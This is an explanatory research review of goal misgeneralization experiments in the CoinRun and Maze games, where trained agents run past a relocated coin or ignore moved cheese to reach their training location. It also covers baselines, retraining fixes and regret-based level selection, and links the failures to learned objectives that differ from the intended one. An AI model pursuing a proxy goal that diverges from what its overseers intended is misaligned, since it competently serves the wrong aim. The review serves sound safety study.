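# Goals or location habits? The experiments that moved the coin in CoinRun and the cheese in mazes

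## The two environments and the question they raise

CoinRun and Maze are two small video games on which researchers train and test neural networks. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps across a side-scrolling level to reach a coin. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. In 2021, a group of researchers trained networks on levels where the coin or the cheese was always in the same place, then tested them on levels where it had been moved. The networks mostly kept going to the old place. People have since disagreed about what the networks had learned. Some think they learned to pursue the wrong goal competently. Others think they learned a habit of heading right or upward, or a loose set of tendencies that looks like a goal only from outside.

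In what follows, "agent" means the trained network that picks the actions in the game. The literature also calls it the policy.

### The games

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, an environment built at OpenAI to test how well agents play levels they did not see in training. The character starts at the far left, and the coin is at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The agent is rewarded only for taking the coin. The level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a numeric seed. It first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which governs the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles occur. Nearly everything therefore varies from level to level, but the coin is always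 at the far right.

A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) put a revised CoinRun into Procgen, a suite of sixteen such games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In each game the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that only seven of these actions have different effects in CoinRun and that the reward for the coin is 10.

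The view in CoinRun follows the character, so in all but the shortest levels the coin is out of sight at the start. An agent that seeks coins therefore has to run right for most of the level, and until then it behaves like an agent that simply runs right. A measurement in the Procgen paper gives a rough idea of how well running right works by itself. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked out to find out what score is trivially achievable, and in CoinRun they put that score at 5 out of 10. Since the score for a level is either 10 or 0, the blind policy must have reached the coin about half the time, presumably by pressing right and jumping.

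In Maze the agent sees the whole maze from the first step. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and can move up, down, left or right. The generator picks a random size between 3×3 and 25×25 and lays out the maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which removes a wall only if the squares on either side are not yet connected. The maze therefore has no loops, and exactly one direct route joins any two squares. Unless the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, the routes to the cheese and the corner share a first stretch and then split at one square, which Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) call the decision square in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

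In the standard game, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. For the 2021 experiments, the researchers fixed it in the top-right corner during training. Mini and colleagues analyzed a network from this line of work that had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5×5 squares (the training region).

### Reward, actor and critic

Reinforcement learning trains a network with rewards, without giving it a description of the task. The network receives a picture, outputs an action and receives a numerical reward, which in these games is 0 at nearly every step and 10 at the coin or the cheese. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

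The agents here have two outputs on top of one shared image-processing network. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic, or value function, estimates the reward still to come. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.999, so a state from which the agent is certain to reach the coin in *k* steps has a value of 10 × 0.999^*k*, about 9.05 at a hundred steps and very nearly 10 right beside the coin. During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. After training, the actor alone picks the moves, so they can conflict with the critic's estimates. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of an earlier CoinRun network, traced which objects on the screen the critic's estimate depended on. This report returns to that technique when it discusses the end wall.

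An agent needs to train on many levels to play new ones well. With 100 training levels, the better of the two network designs that Cobbe and colleagues tried in 2018 scored 99 out of 100 on those levels but only 67 on new ones. With 16,000 levels, it scored 98 on both. The relocation experiments trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Agents trained at that scale are generally skilled at running, jumping and finding their way, so lack of practice is unlikely to be the reason one misses a coin.

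### Two rewards that pay the same

Suppose a level has eleven columns, numbered 0 to 10, and the character starts in column 0. The reward function *R*_coin gives 10 when the character touches the coin, and *R*_end gives 10 when the character first reaches column 10. In every training level, the coin fills the only open square of column 10, so the two functions always give the same reward at the same moment. Both give 10 if the character gets across and nothing if it dies on the way. Training with *R*_end instead of *R*_coin and the same random seed would therefore produce a network with identical weights.

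Now put the coin on a ledge above column 4 and compare two policies, both of which play the training levels perfectly.

| Policy | Training: coin in column 10 | Test: coin above column 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the coin | *R*_coin = 10, *R*_end = 10 | *R*_coin = 10, *R*_end = 0 |
| Runs to the right end | *R*_coin = 10, *R*_end = 10 | *R*_coin = 0, *R*_end = 10 |

(The first policy earns nothing from *R*_end in the test because the level stops when it takes the coin.) *R*_coin is the intended objective, the one the agent is rewarded for in training. The right-hand end is a proxy, meaning a feature that accompanies reward in training but may not do so later. A relocation test runs the finished agent, with no further learning, on levels like the one in the right-hand column. The ledge matters because both policies would have taken a coin lying on the ground in column 4, and the test would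 not have distinguished them.

The rewards cannot favour one row of the table over the other, so the outcome depends on the inductive bias of the training process, which is its tendency to reach some solutions before others. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) expected a network to learn a proxy more readily when the proxy is simpler than the true reward, gives feedback more often, or is easier to predict. "Move right" is a simple proxy because it amounts to pressing one button.

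Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to single out the coin. Nothing in training marked it as the goal, and a person who had only ever seen coins at the right-hand end might also run past one on a ledge. They want to study this ambiguity because more realistic tasks are likely to have many features that track the reward in training and stop tracking it afterwards. That seems a good reason to care about such cases. Because of the ambiguity, we can learn about the bias of the training process from a relocation test, but not about any mistake the agent made with the evidence it had.

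### Where the idea and the name come from

Before these experiments, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analysed the possibility that a trained network might itself be an optimizer, searching for actions that do well by its own objective. The paper named this mesa-optimization. If it happens, the network's objective is not guaranteed to match the one used in training.

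Later that year Evan Hubinger sketched an experiment to look for such a mismatch. An agent would train on small mazes where a green arrow marks the exit, then be tested on larger mazes with the arrow somewhere else. Matthew Barnett followed within days with a grid of keys and chests. The agent is rewarded for opening chests but not for picking up keys, and keys are scarce in training but plentiful in the test, so the test would reveal an agent that had learned to gather keys. Hubinger's maze reverses the roles in the later cheese experiment, with the place as the intended target and the visible object as the proxy. The levels look much the same in both experiments, and the designer's intention determines which generalization counts as wrong.

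Koch and colleagues built versions of both proposals and added CoinRun. They called what they found an objective robustness failure, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in unfamiliar conditions but pursues an objective other than the one it was trained on. The objective it appears to pursue is its behavioural objective. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they counted an agent as having a behavioural objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does. They did not assume that the network represents the objective internally.

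"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes this kind of failure as worse than an ordinary breakdown, because a competent agent can apply its skills to the wrong thing, while an incompetent one can at most cause accidents.

The group presented a revised paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022 under the name that stuck. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate a failure of capabilities to carry over from goal misgeneralization, where the capabilities carry over and the policy pursues the wrong goal. Rohin Shah had proposed the term. One reason for adopting it was to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, in which the designers write down the wrong reward and the agent scores highly on it. Here the reward is correct and the agent scores badly. (The revised paper also gives the definition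 a mathematical form, which has a section of its own below.)

The new name applies the word "goal" to a behaviour whose inner cause nobody had yet examined, and readers can easily take it to mean more than its definition does. The revised paper says that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that the experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### Four readings of the same behaviour

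An agent runs past the coin to the end of the level. At least four explanations fit this behaviour, so it does not show by itself which one is right. But the explanations imply different results when an experimenter changes something else.

One possibility is that the agent has learned the wrong goal, such as being at the right-hand end of the level or in the top-right corner of the maze, and uses its skills to get there. If so, it should pass a moved coin. Started from an unfamiliar square, it should still find its way to the same place, going left or taking a detour if the layout requires it. Its distance from the cheese should make no difference, because the cheese is not its goal. If an experimenter makes the end wall passable, an agent whose goal is to stand at the wall should stop there or come back to it, but one whose goal is to be as far right as possible should go straight through.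 The strongest version of this reading also claims that the network contains an explicit goal, meaning an internal state that represents the outcome and that the rest of the network uses to select actions. Watching the agent play cannot directly confirm that such a state exists.

On the **heuristic** reading, the agent has a rule that steers it in a direction or toward a place without reference to the rewarded object. The simplest such rule is "press right and clear whatever is in the way". This rule also makes the agent pass a moved coin, and it ignores distances. But an agent following it would always continue through a passable wall, and would never turn back if it started to the right of the old coin position. In Maze, an agent that only pushes up and right will stall in a dead end whenever the single route to the corner first leads down or left, so one that solves those mazes must be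 using the layout somehow. A rule refined enough to use the layout and steer to the corner from anywhere predicts the same moves as the goal reading in all of these tests. The two then differ only in what goes on inside the network, and on some philosophical accounts of desire perhaps not even there.

On the **disposition bundle** reading, the agent has several separate tendencies, each triggered by its own conditions, with no single goal behind them. It goes toward the cheese when the cheese is close and toward the corner otherwise. This is closest to the view of Mini and colleagues, though their phrase is "multiple context-dependent goals". The reading predicts that the outcome of a relocation test should vary from maze to maze, and that distances should help to predict it. An agent with one goal that weighed cheese against corner could also produce variation, but if it planned well, it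 would respond to the number of steps to the cheese. A tendency triggered by the sight of nearby cheese might respond to straight-line distance, even with a wall in between. Moving the start square should change the behaviour to the extent that it changes which triggers are present. For a passable wall, the reading makes no firm prediction until someone specifies which tendencies the bundle contains.

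In a **capability failure**, the agent has lost its competence in the changed levels. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this by altering the contrast of the image the agent receives. In a relocation test, such an agent should die, stall or wander with no steady destination. Moving the start should be especially damaging to a policy like the one in the revised paper by Koch and colleagues, which has memorised one path from start to goal and behaves randomly off it. A passable wall or a new distance might also disrupt the agent because it is unfamiliar, but would not steer it in any particular direction.

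The line between this last account and the others is less sharp than it sounds. Suppose a network detects coins only when they lie next to the end wall, where every training coin lay. It would run past a coin on a ledge because its later layers would receive no signal that a coin was there. It would still jump and dodge flawlessly, so the usual test would count this as goal misgeneralization, even though the network failed because it could not detect the coin in its new position.

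## Moving the coin and the cheese after training

### The CoinRun test

In 2021 Koch and colleagues trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the far right, and then tested them on new levels with the coin at a random spot the character could reach. The types of obstacles, the controls and the wall at the end of the level stayed the same. New layouts alone reduce reward only slightly for agents trained on 100,000 levels, so a large drop in reward should come from moving the coin.

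Reward dropped. The agents mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before. Sometimes they ran or jumped into the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across ten training runs with different random seeds, so it does not depend on the luck of one run.

The network has no recurrent layers and receives only the current frame, so it can react to a coin only while the coin is on the screen. Once the coin has scrolled out of view, even an agent that went for every coin it saw would run to the end of the level. The informative moments are therefore those when the coin is in plain view and the agent keeps moving right.

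Networks trained by other people behave similarly. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the forum post that accompanied the first paper, also tested the published network from *Understanding RL Vision* on the levels with the moved coin. That network too ignored the coin unless it ran into it. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the network, pointed out in a comment that it had trained on the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks some grey squares in the top left of the picture. The network still ran and jumped well, but the altered picture might have contributed to its passing the coin. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind avoided that complication by training their own agent, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result.

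Koch and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to "reach the far right end of the level". A year later, Langosco and colleagues described the learned proxy as moving right. They conceded that other objectives would fit, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall, and ran another experiment with a permeable wall to tell them apart. Moving the coin cannot distinguish between these objectives, because the wall is still at the far right end of the level.

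### How the researchers sorted the outcomes

When the coin is moved, the agent can take it, reach the end of the level without it, or do neither because it dies or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues call the second outcome goal misgeneralization and the third a failure of capability. Taking the coin counts as a success whether the agent aimed for it or bumped into it.

The two versions of the paper measure these rates differently. In 2021, Koch and colleagues measured both failure rates on levels with a relocated coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues measured goal misgeneralization on those levels, but capability failure in the training environments, where the coin is usually at the end. The 2022 method is a cleaner check that the agent can still play, but its two rates describe different sets of levels, so they can't be added to work out how often the agent took the coin. An agent that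 passes a moved coin and then falls into lava seems to count in neither rate.

### The maze with the cheese in the corner

For the maze experiment, Koch and colleagues changed the training levels and left the test as the standard game. They trained the mouse with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then put it in ordinary mazes with the cheese at a random spot. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. (The main text of the 2021 paper has "lower right corner" in two places, but its figure caption, the forum post and the 2022 paper all have the upper right.)

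For both games, Koch and colleagues proposed that training had favoured a policy that is simple in terms of actions, namely moving as far right as possible. A commenter on the forum post, adamShimi, objected that navigating to the top-right corner of the maze seems much more complex than always moving right. The objection looks correct, since a mouse that regularly reaches the corner must have learned to use the layout of the maze to get there, and a rule about which buttons to press is not enough for that. In CoinRun, pressing right and jumping produces most of the observed behaviour, and the test doesn't show whether the agent does anything more elaborate.

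The reward in the maze experiment is hard to interpret because a mouse heading for the corner sometimes finds the cheese on the way. On the smallest grid, 3×3, Kruskal's algorithm leaves seven open squares, and the route from the bottom-left corner to the top-right corner covers five of them. If the cheese can lie on any open square except the mouse's own, the corner-seeking mouse reaches it in four cases out of six. A 25×25 maze has 337 open squares and the shortest possible route covers 49, so the mouse finds the cheese at least one time in seven, and more often when the route is longer. Langosco and colleagues plotted the average reward in random mazes without a baseline for these chance finds, so part of any reward above zero is not evidence that the mouse responds to cheese.

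The failure also appears outside Procgen. In the procedurally generated grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy. Training focused on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score made agents more robust. The network that Mini and colleagues studied, trained with the cheese in a 5×5 region, behaved less uniformly than the fixed-corner agent.

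### An invisible coin

Chance hits matter even more in CoinRun, because the agent has to cross the whole level and the coin is somewhere along the way. If an agent takes the coin in half of the levels where it was moved, we can't tell whether it cares about coins at all without knowing how often it would have taken the coin by chance.

Langosco and colleagues estimated this by treating the coin as invisible. One can picture the agent playing a level with no coin in its image while the program records whether the character touches a hidden spot. Every hit on that spot is accidental, because the agent has nothing to aim at. This method can hold the agent's skill constant. The same agent runs the same kind of level, and only the visibility of the coin changes, so any difference in how often it reaches the spot should come from seeing the coin.

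They found that the rate of goal misgeneralization was lower than this baseline, even for agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level during training. This appears to mean that agents missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, and so had a slight tendency to go for it. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely".

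The remark deserves little weight, however, because the baseline is not clearly defined. Langosco and colleagues describe it in the text as the rate at which an agent would capture an invisible coin, but they plot it on an axis of failures, so the line presumably shows how often the agent would miss the coin. The paper does not make clear whether those misses include levels in which the agent dies, and this affects the comparison. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an agent with no interest in coins plays 100 levels in which the coin has been moved. It touches the coin in 55, misses it and reaches the end in 35, and dies without touching it in 10. Its rate of goal misgeneralization is 35 percent, since that outcome requires reaching the end. If the baseline counts deaths as misses, it is 45 percent, and the agent falls ten points below it despite ignoring the coin. If the baseline excludes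 deaths, it is also 35 percent, and an agent that scored below it would be showing a real pull toward the coin.

### The rerun on 50,000 levels

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the test with a different baseline and published exact figures. Several of them worked at Aligned AI, which was developing a method to prevent this kind of failure. They followed the 2022 training recipe, then tested the agent on 50,000 new levels with the coin at random positions. The agent took the coin in 59.13 percent of them.

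An agent can take many coins just by moving right at random. Armstrong and colleagues ran an untrained baseline agent that switched at random among moving right, moving right while jumping, and moving right while pressing down. It took 55.50 percent of the coins. The agent trained for 200 million steps took 3.63 percentage points more, or about 1,800 extra coins in 50,000 levels. The sampling error on each percentage is only about 0.2 points, so the choice of levels doesn't explain the gap. The gap could still vary between training runs, and Armstrong and colleagues describe only one trained agent.

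They then tried to produce an agent that does go for the coin, without giving it any reward on the relocated levels. Their method is called ACE, for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, and it works in several steps:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, which supply examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations. Each example contains the last two images and a bar that encodes the action taken.
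2. The agent explores 50 relocated levels, mostly moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. It receives no rewards there.
3. ACE compares the new images with the old examples and produces two candidate reward functions. One turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end, the other to getting the coin.
4. Either the agent aims for the average of the two candidates (the "prudent" version), or a person looks at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the right one.
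5. In the version with the human choice, the agent trains for another 100,000 steps on relocated levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

The third step is the most important, and outsiders cannot check it. Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as proprietary and have not published how it arrives at its candidates. The resulting agents' scores are still useful here because they measure how agents with different rewards do on the same test.

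| Agent | What it had to go on in the relocated levels | Coins taken | Above the random mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rightward mover | nothing | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | nothing | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | average of two inferred rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent | one inferred reward, picked by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent, based on the ratio of the two surpluses, 16.20 to 3.63. The retrained agent gets the coin in 72% of levels, compared with 59% for the standard agent, and still fails in more than a quarter of them.

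The retrained agent helps in judging the size of the standard agent's surplus, because it shows that an agent can score well above 59 percent on these levels. An agent rewarded for coins can get at least 16 points above the random mover, and the standard agent covers a little over a fifth of that distance. The true ceiling is probably higher, because the ACE agent had only 100,000 steps to adjust to its new reward, one two-thousandth of the original training. Cobbe and colleagues' best agent in 2018 took 98 of 100 coins on new levels with the coin at the end. If a fully trained coin-seeker could do as well with the coin elsewhere, the standard agent would have covered less than a tenth of the distance. This is only a rough guide, because coins on awkward ledges may be harder to reach.

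These figures are not comparable with those in the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that their score is quite different from that paper's. They report that one of its authors confirmed using a different baseline but considered Armstrong and colleagues' scoring reasonable.

It also matters where the retraining happens. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried a related repair in the maze. They paused training two-thirds of the way through and showed some of the mouse's runs to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model. In 80 percent of queries, it noticed that the cheese and its location could not be told apart. They then had it compare runs in mazes with the cheese at random positions, and fitted a reward model to its preferences. But they continued training with this reward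 model in the original mazes. When the cheese had always been in the corner, the mouse generalized no better than before. One would expect this, since a reward for cheese and a reward for the corner agree in every one of those mazes, however good the reward model is. The ACE agent, by contrast, trained on levels where the two rewards disagree.

### Is the surplus a pull toward the coin?

The 3.63 points could have two explanations. The standard agent may have a weak tendency to go for coins, which its tendency to go right usually overrides. Or it may have no such tendency and just survive longer. The random mover runs into monsters, falls into lava and gets stuck, which stops it from reaching coins further along. A trained agent that avoids these hazards would pick up more coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues favour this second explanation, but their baseline cannot confirm it, because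 the random mover differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in any interest in coins.

They checked this by looking at what the agent did in particular levels. In one, the agent has reached the end and jumps up and down against the right wall, with the coin still on the screen below and behind it. It never turns back, although a level lasts up to 1,000 steps and it doesn't need memory to locate a visible coin. In the same situation, the ACE agent goes back and takes the coin, so going back is possible, and any pull the coin has on the standard agent is too weak to turn it around here.

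I would not take this as proof that there is no pull at all, though.

In training, the agent never had to act at the wall, because it touched the coin on arrival and the level ended. Its jumping there may therefore be little more than an untrained reaction to an unfamiliar image. A weak attraction to the coin would be easier to see earlier in the level, when the coin lies slightly off the agent's path and a small detour would reach it. Armstrong and colleagues give examples of such cases but no count.

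Avoiding hazards can also make an agent miss coins. In another of their levels, the coin lies near some monsters. The standard agent stays stuck on the left and never approaches them, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin, which ends the level before the monsters matter. The surplus of 3.63 points is therefore the net result of the coins the agent gains by surviving, those it loses by holding back, and any it takes because it saw them.

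Evidence from inside the network could help, since an agent that does not detect the coin cannot be drawn to it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. They let a standard CoinRun agent hand over control to an expert agent trained on such levels. When set to ask for help whenever it was unsure of its next action, the standard agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

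Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers to decide at each step which agent should act. One controller, which received the raw image, called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the standard agent's internal features, called the expert 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it. It called the expert mainly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the standard agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

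If they are right, the agent has no pull toward the coin, and better survival explains the whole surplus. But the inference is indirect, because the controller may have relied on ledges as an easy cue that led to high reward, even if the features held some fainter trace of the coin. jbkjr and Langosco had earlier found signs of such a trace in the published network. On levels where the coin had been moved, several of its features responded to images containing coins, though mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and they called these results inconclusive. A classifier trained to detect the coin from the agent's features would be a more sensitive test than a controller trained to win levels.

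## Changing how often the object leaves its usual place in training

The agents in the relocation tests had trained only on levels where the coin or the cheese was in its usual place. If the object is sometimes elsewhere during training, going to the usual place earns less reward than going to the object, so the training algorithm can correct that habit. Several groups have varied how often the object is moved, or how far, to find out how much variation an agent needs before it goes for the object.

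### Random coins in a share of the levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the training levels, then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed at random. Random placement in 2 percent of training levels sharply reduced goal misgeneralization, by about two-thirds according to adamShimi's comment on the 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco. Larger shares reduced it further. The researchers tried no share between 0 and 2 percent, so smaller shares may also reduce it.

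If the 2 percent share applied to the usual 100,000 levels, about 2,000 of them had a moved coin. An agent that ignores those coins loses very little reward on average. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested took 59 percent of moved coins without really aiming for them. A similar agent would miss the coin in about 0.8 percent of the levels in the mixture and lose 0.08 points out of 10. But the training algorithm also responds to individual outcomes. Each time an agent runs past a coin and earns nothing, the outcome falls short of the critic's estimate, and the algorithm makes the moves that led there less likely. A few thousand such levels, played repeatedly, can evidently change what the network does when it sees a coin.

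The same plot also shows that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. adamShimi suggested that a few random coins might teach an agent that running right is not enough before it can do anything more complicated. The increase could also be a side effect of going for coins, since an agent that leaves the easy route for a coin on an awkward ledge meets hazards it would otherwise have run past.

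Either way, the trend affects how we read the drop in goal misgeneralization. If an agent that used to run past the coin now turns toward it and falls into lava, the rate goes down although the agent takes no more coins than before. This could explain some of the drop in the 2021 plot, which counted both failures on levels with moved coins. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because the agents do go for coins when the share is high, but a plot of coins taken would have shown how much.

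### Coins in the last fifth of the level

In the CoinRun experiment of *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind did measure coins taken, and they varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. They chose a horizontal position for the coin, then dropped it until it landed on something solid. They also used a different training algorithm, around a hundred million training levels, and a network with an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next. They averaged over ten training runs and tested each on 1,000 episodes.

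The agent trained with the coin at the very end behaved as in the earlier experiments. When the coin was in the middle of the level, it usually ran past and stayed at the end until time ran out. Unlike the earlier networks, this agent had a memory, so the coin scrolling off the screen does not explain its behavior in the same way. Shah and colleagues also ran it on levels where the coin was invisible, and it earned almost the same reward, so this agent, at least, was collecting coins by chance. This comparison is cleaner than the invisible-coin baseline in the 2022 paper because it uses average reward for both conditions.

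When the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level during training, the agent learned to take coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one. Shah and colleagues call this training setup mild diversity. They describe sampling positions in steps of 10 percent, which would put the coin at 80, 90 or 100 percent of the level's length, and therefore short of the end in about two levels out of three. In the 2 percent experiment, the coin moved much less often but could be placed anywhere in the level.

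Coins in the last fifth of a level teach an agent about coins in the first fifth, probably in large part because the camera follows the character. A coin at 80 percent of a long level appears among crates and monsters with no end wall in sight, and so does a coin at 30 percent. A network that has learned to take a coin at 80 percent will therefore tend to take one at 30 percent, even if it has learned nothing general about coins and places.

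### A larger corner for the cheese

In Maze, where the cheese is always on the screen, Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the training region. They placed the cheese at random within a square in the top-right corner, with a side ranging from 1 to 16, then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but the agents kept using location as a proxy "until the region is quite large". The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner reliably predicts where the cheese is only in the smallest region.

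The result is stranger because mazes vary in size. If the generator draws its twelve sizes (odd side lengths from 3 to 25) equally often, a region of side 5 completely covers one maze in six, and a region of side 15 completely covers more than half of them. So the agents had seen plenty of mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but those mazes were small.

Small mazes teach little, however, because the route to the corner passes through much of the maze anyway. In larger mazes, every piece of cheese an agent sees in training lies near the corner. A mouse that heads for the corner and turns off to the cheese once it is close loses almost nothing, since a detour of 20 steps costs only 2 percent of the reward at a discount of 0.999 per step. Such a mouse scores nearly full marks in training and still fails when the cheese lies near the start. The training reward pushes only weakly against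 this policy at any moderate region size, which may be why the location proxy lasted so long. (A later section compares the choices of networks trained on different regions.)

### Choosing levels by regret

If the levels that would correct an agent are rare, random sampling rarely picks them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether a program that picks levels based on the agent's mistakes would do better. They built a grid maze called "cheese in the corner", 13 squares on a side, where each square has a 25 percent chance of being a wall. The mouse starts at a random square, and the episode lasts at most 128 steps. In most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner. In the rest, which the researchers varied from 0.001 to 10 percent of levels, it is at a random square. They call the second kind distinguishing, because in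 nearly all of these levels a mouse that goes to the corner and a mouse that goes to the cheese get different rewards.

Regret is the gap between the best return any policy could get in a level and the return this policy gets. In this game the cheese pays 1, discounted by 0.999 for each step after the first, so the best return for cheese *d* steps away is 0.999^(*d*−1). Take a mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there:

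| Level | Best possible return | Return of the corner-seeker | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 20 steps away | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0 |
| Cheese 12 steps away, on the mouse's way to the corner | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0 |
| Cheese 12 steps away, off the mouse's route | 0.989 | 0 | 0.989 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the third level has any regret, so only that level could teach this mouse anything. The last row shows why picking the levels with the lowest scores works badly. When the researchers tried it, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 percent of the mazes the program stored for most training mixtures, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

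Suppose 1 percent of the training levels look like the third row and the rest like the first. The corner-seeker then loses less than 0.01 per level on average. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within 0.01 of the best, it can stop at the corner-seeker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy is no larger than the training's tolerance, some policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy everywhere. They prove only that such a policy exists, not that a network is likely to learn it.

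Minimax regret training aims to minimize a policy's regret on the mixture of levels where that regret is greatest. For the corner-seeker, that mixture consists entirely of levels like the third row, and its regret there is 0.989 instead of under 0.01. A policy that always takes the shortest path to the cheese has no regret on any mixture. If a policy's worst-case regret is within some tolerance of the lowest possible value, its average return is within that tolerance of the best possible on every mixture, including one in which the cheese is never in the corner. This guarantee assumes that the policy sees the whole level, and the bound is looser when it doesn't, as in CoinRun.

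Real training only approximates this. The researchers compared ordinary sampling, known as domain randomization, with two existing methods. The first, a form of prioritized level replay, draws new levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, stores the 4,096 levels with the highest regret and trains the agent only on those. The second, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels by adding or removing walls and moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese out of the corner, so ACCEL could make many variants of a rare useful level only after one had been sampled.

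With ordinary sampling, the agents kept going to the corner until about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. With regret-based selection, all the methods generalized properly at 1 percent, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL generalized properly at every share above zero, down to 0.001 percent, when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level from a shortest-path calculation. At zero, it could succeed only in a variant that could also move the cheese when editing levels. The researchers also scored the finished agents with a reward for reaching the corner, which was never used in training. Agents that did badly on the cheese did well on the corner, so they could still get around the maze.

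The 10 percent figure is specific to this environment and amount of training. In a second game, where the cheese sits on a dish in most training levels and the dish acts as the proxy, about 1 percent was enough for agents trained with ordinary sampling to avoid misgeneralizing. At 0.1 percent, these agents misgeneralized at 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued toward 1,500 million. The extra training helped less as the share fell further. In a third game, with keys and chests, the threshold was again about 10 percent, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary sampling when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past successes. That estimate is poor if the agent has rarely opened many chests in such levels.

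In a further experiment, the researchers confined the cheese in the distinguishing levels to a square around the corner and varied the size of the square, as in the training-region sweep in Maze. Ordinary sampling did badly at every size, while the regret-based methods sometimes succeeded. So levels with the cheese only a little way from the corner can correct an agent if training gives those levels enough weight.

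### Why "go right" is learned first

An agent learns to go to a place instead of an object only if the place is easier to learn. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues kept two of the 2021 paper's reasons why an agent might learn a proxy, which are the proxy's simplicity and its density, meaning how often it gives feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who care about food and love.

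CoinRun gives no reward for running right, so the dense feedback for it has to come through the critic. Early in training, some runs reach the coin by luck, and the critic learns that the later parts of a level are worth more than the earlier parts, since fewer hazards remain. After that, clearing a pit and moving on raises the critic's estimate, and the algorithm reinforces the jump at once. Running right gets this kind of support along the whole level, but the coin is on the screen only for the last stretch, where running right already leads to it. By the time the network could learn to pick out coins, its success rate may be so high that hardly any error is left to learn from. This account follows from how the algorithm works, but the CoinRun sweeps tested finished agents, so they did not check it.

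The case for simplicity rests more on intuition. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The second presumably takes more parameters to encode. If a goal constrains fewer of the network's parameters, the rest can vary freely, so the networks that pursue it fill a larger region of the space of possible networks. Training should then be more likely to find a network with the simpler goal. The two writers had not tested this. They suggested perturbing and retraining many networks to measure the size of such regions, or scrambling random parts of a network, since a complex goal should break more easily.

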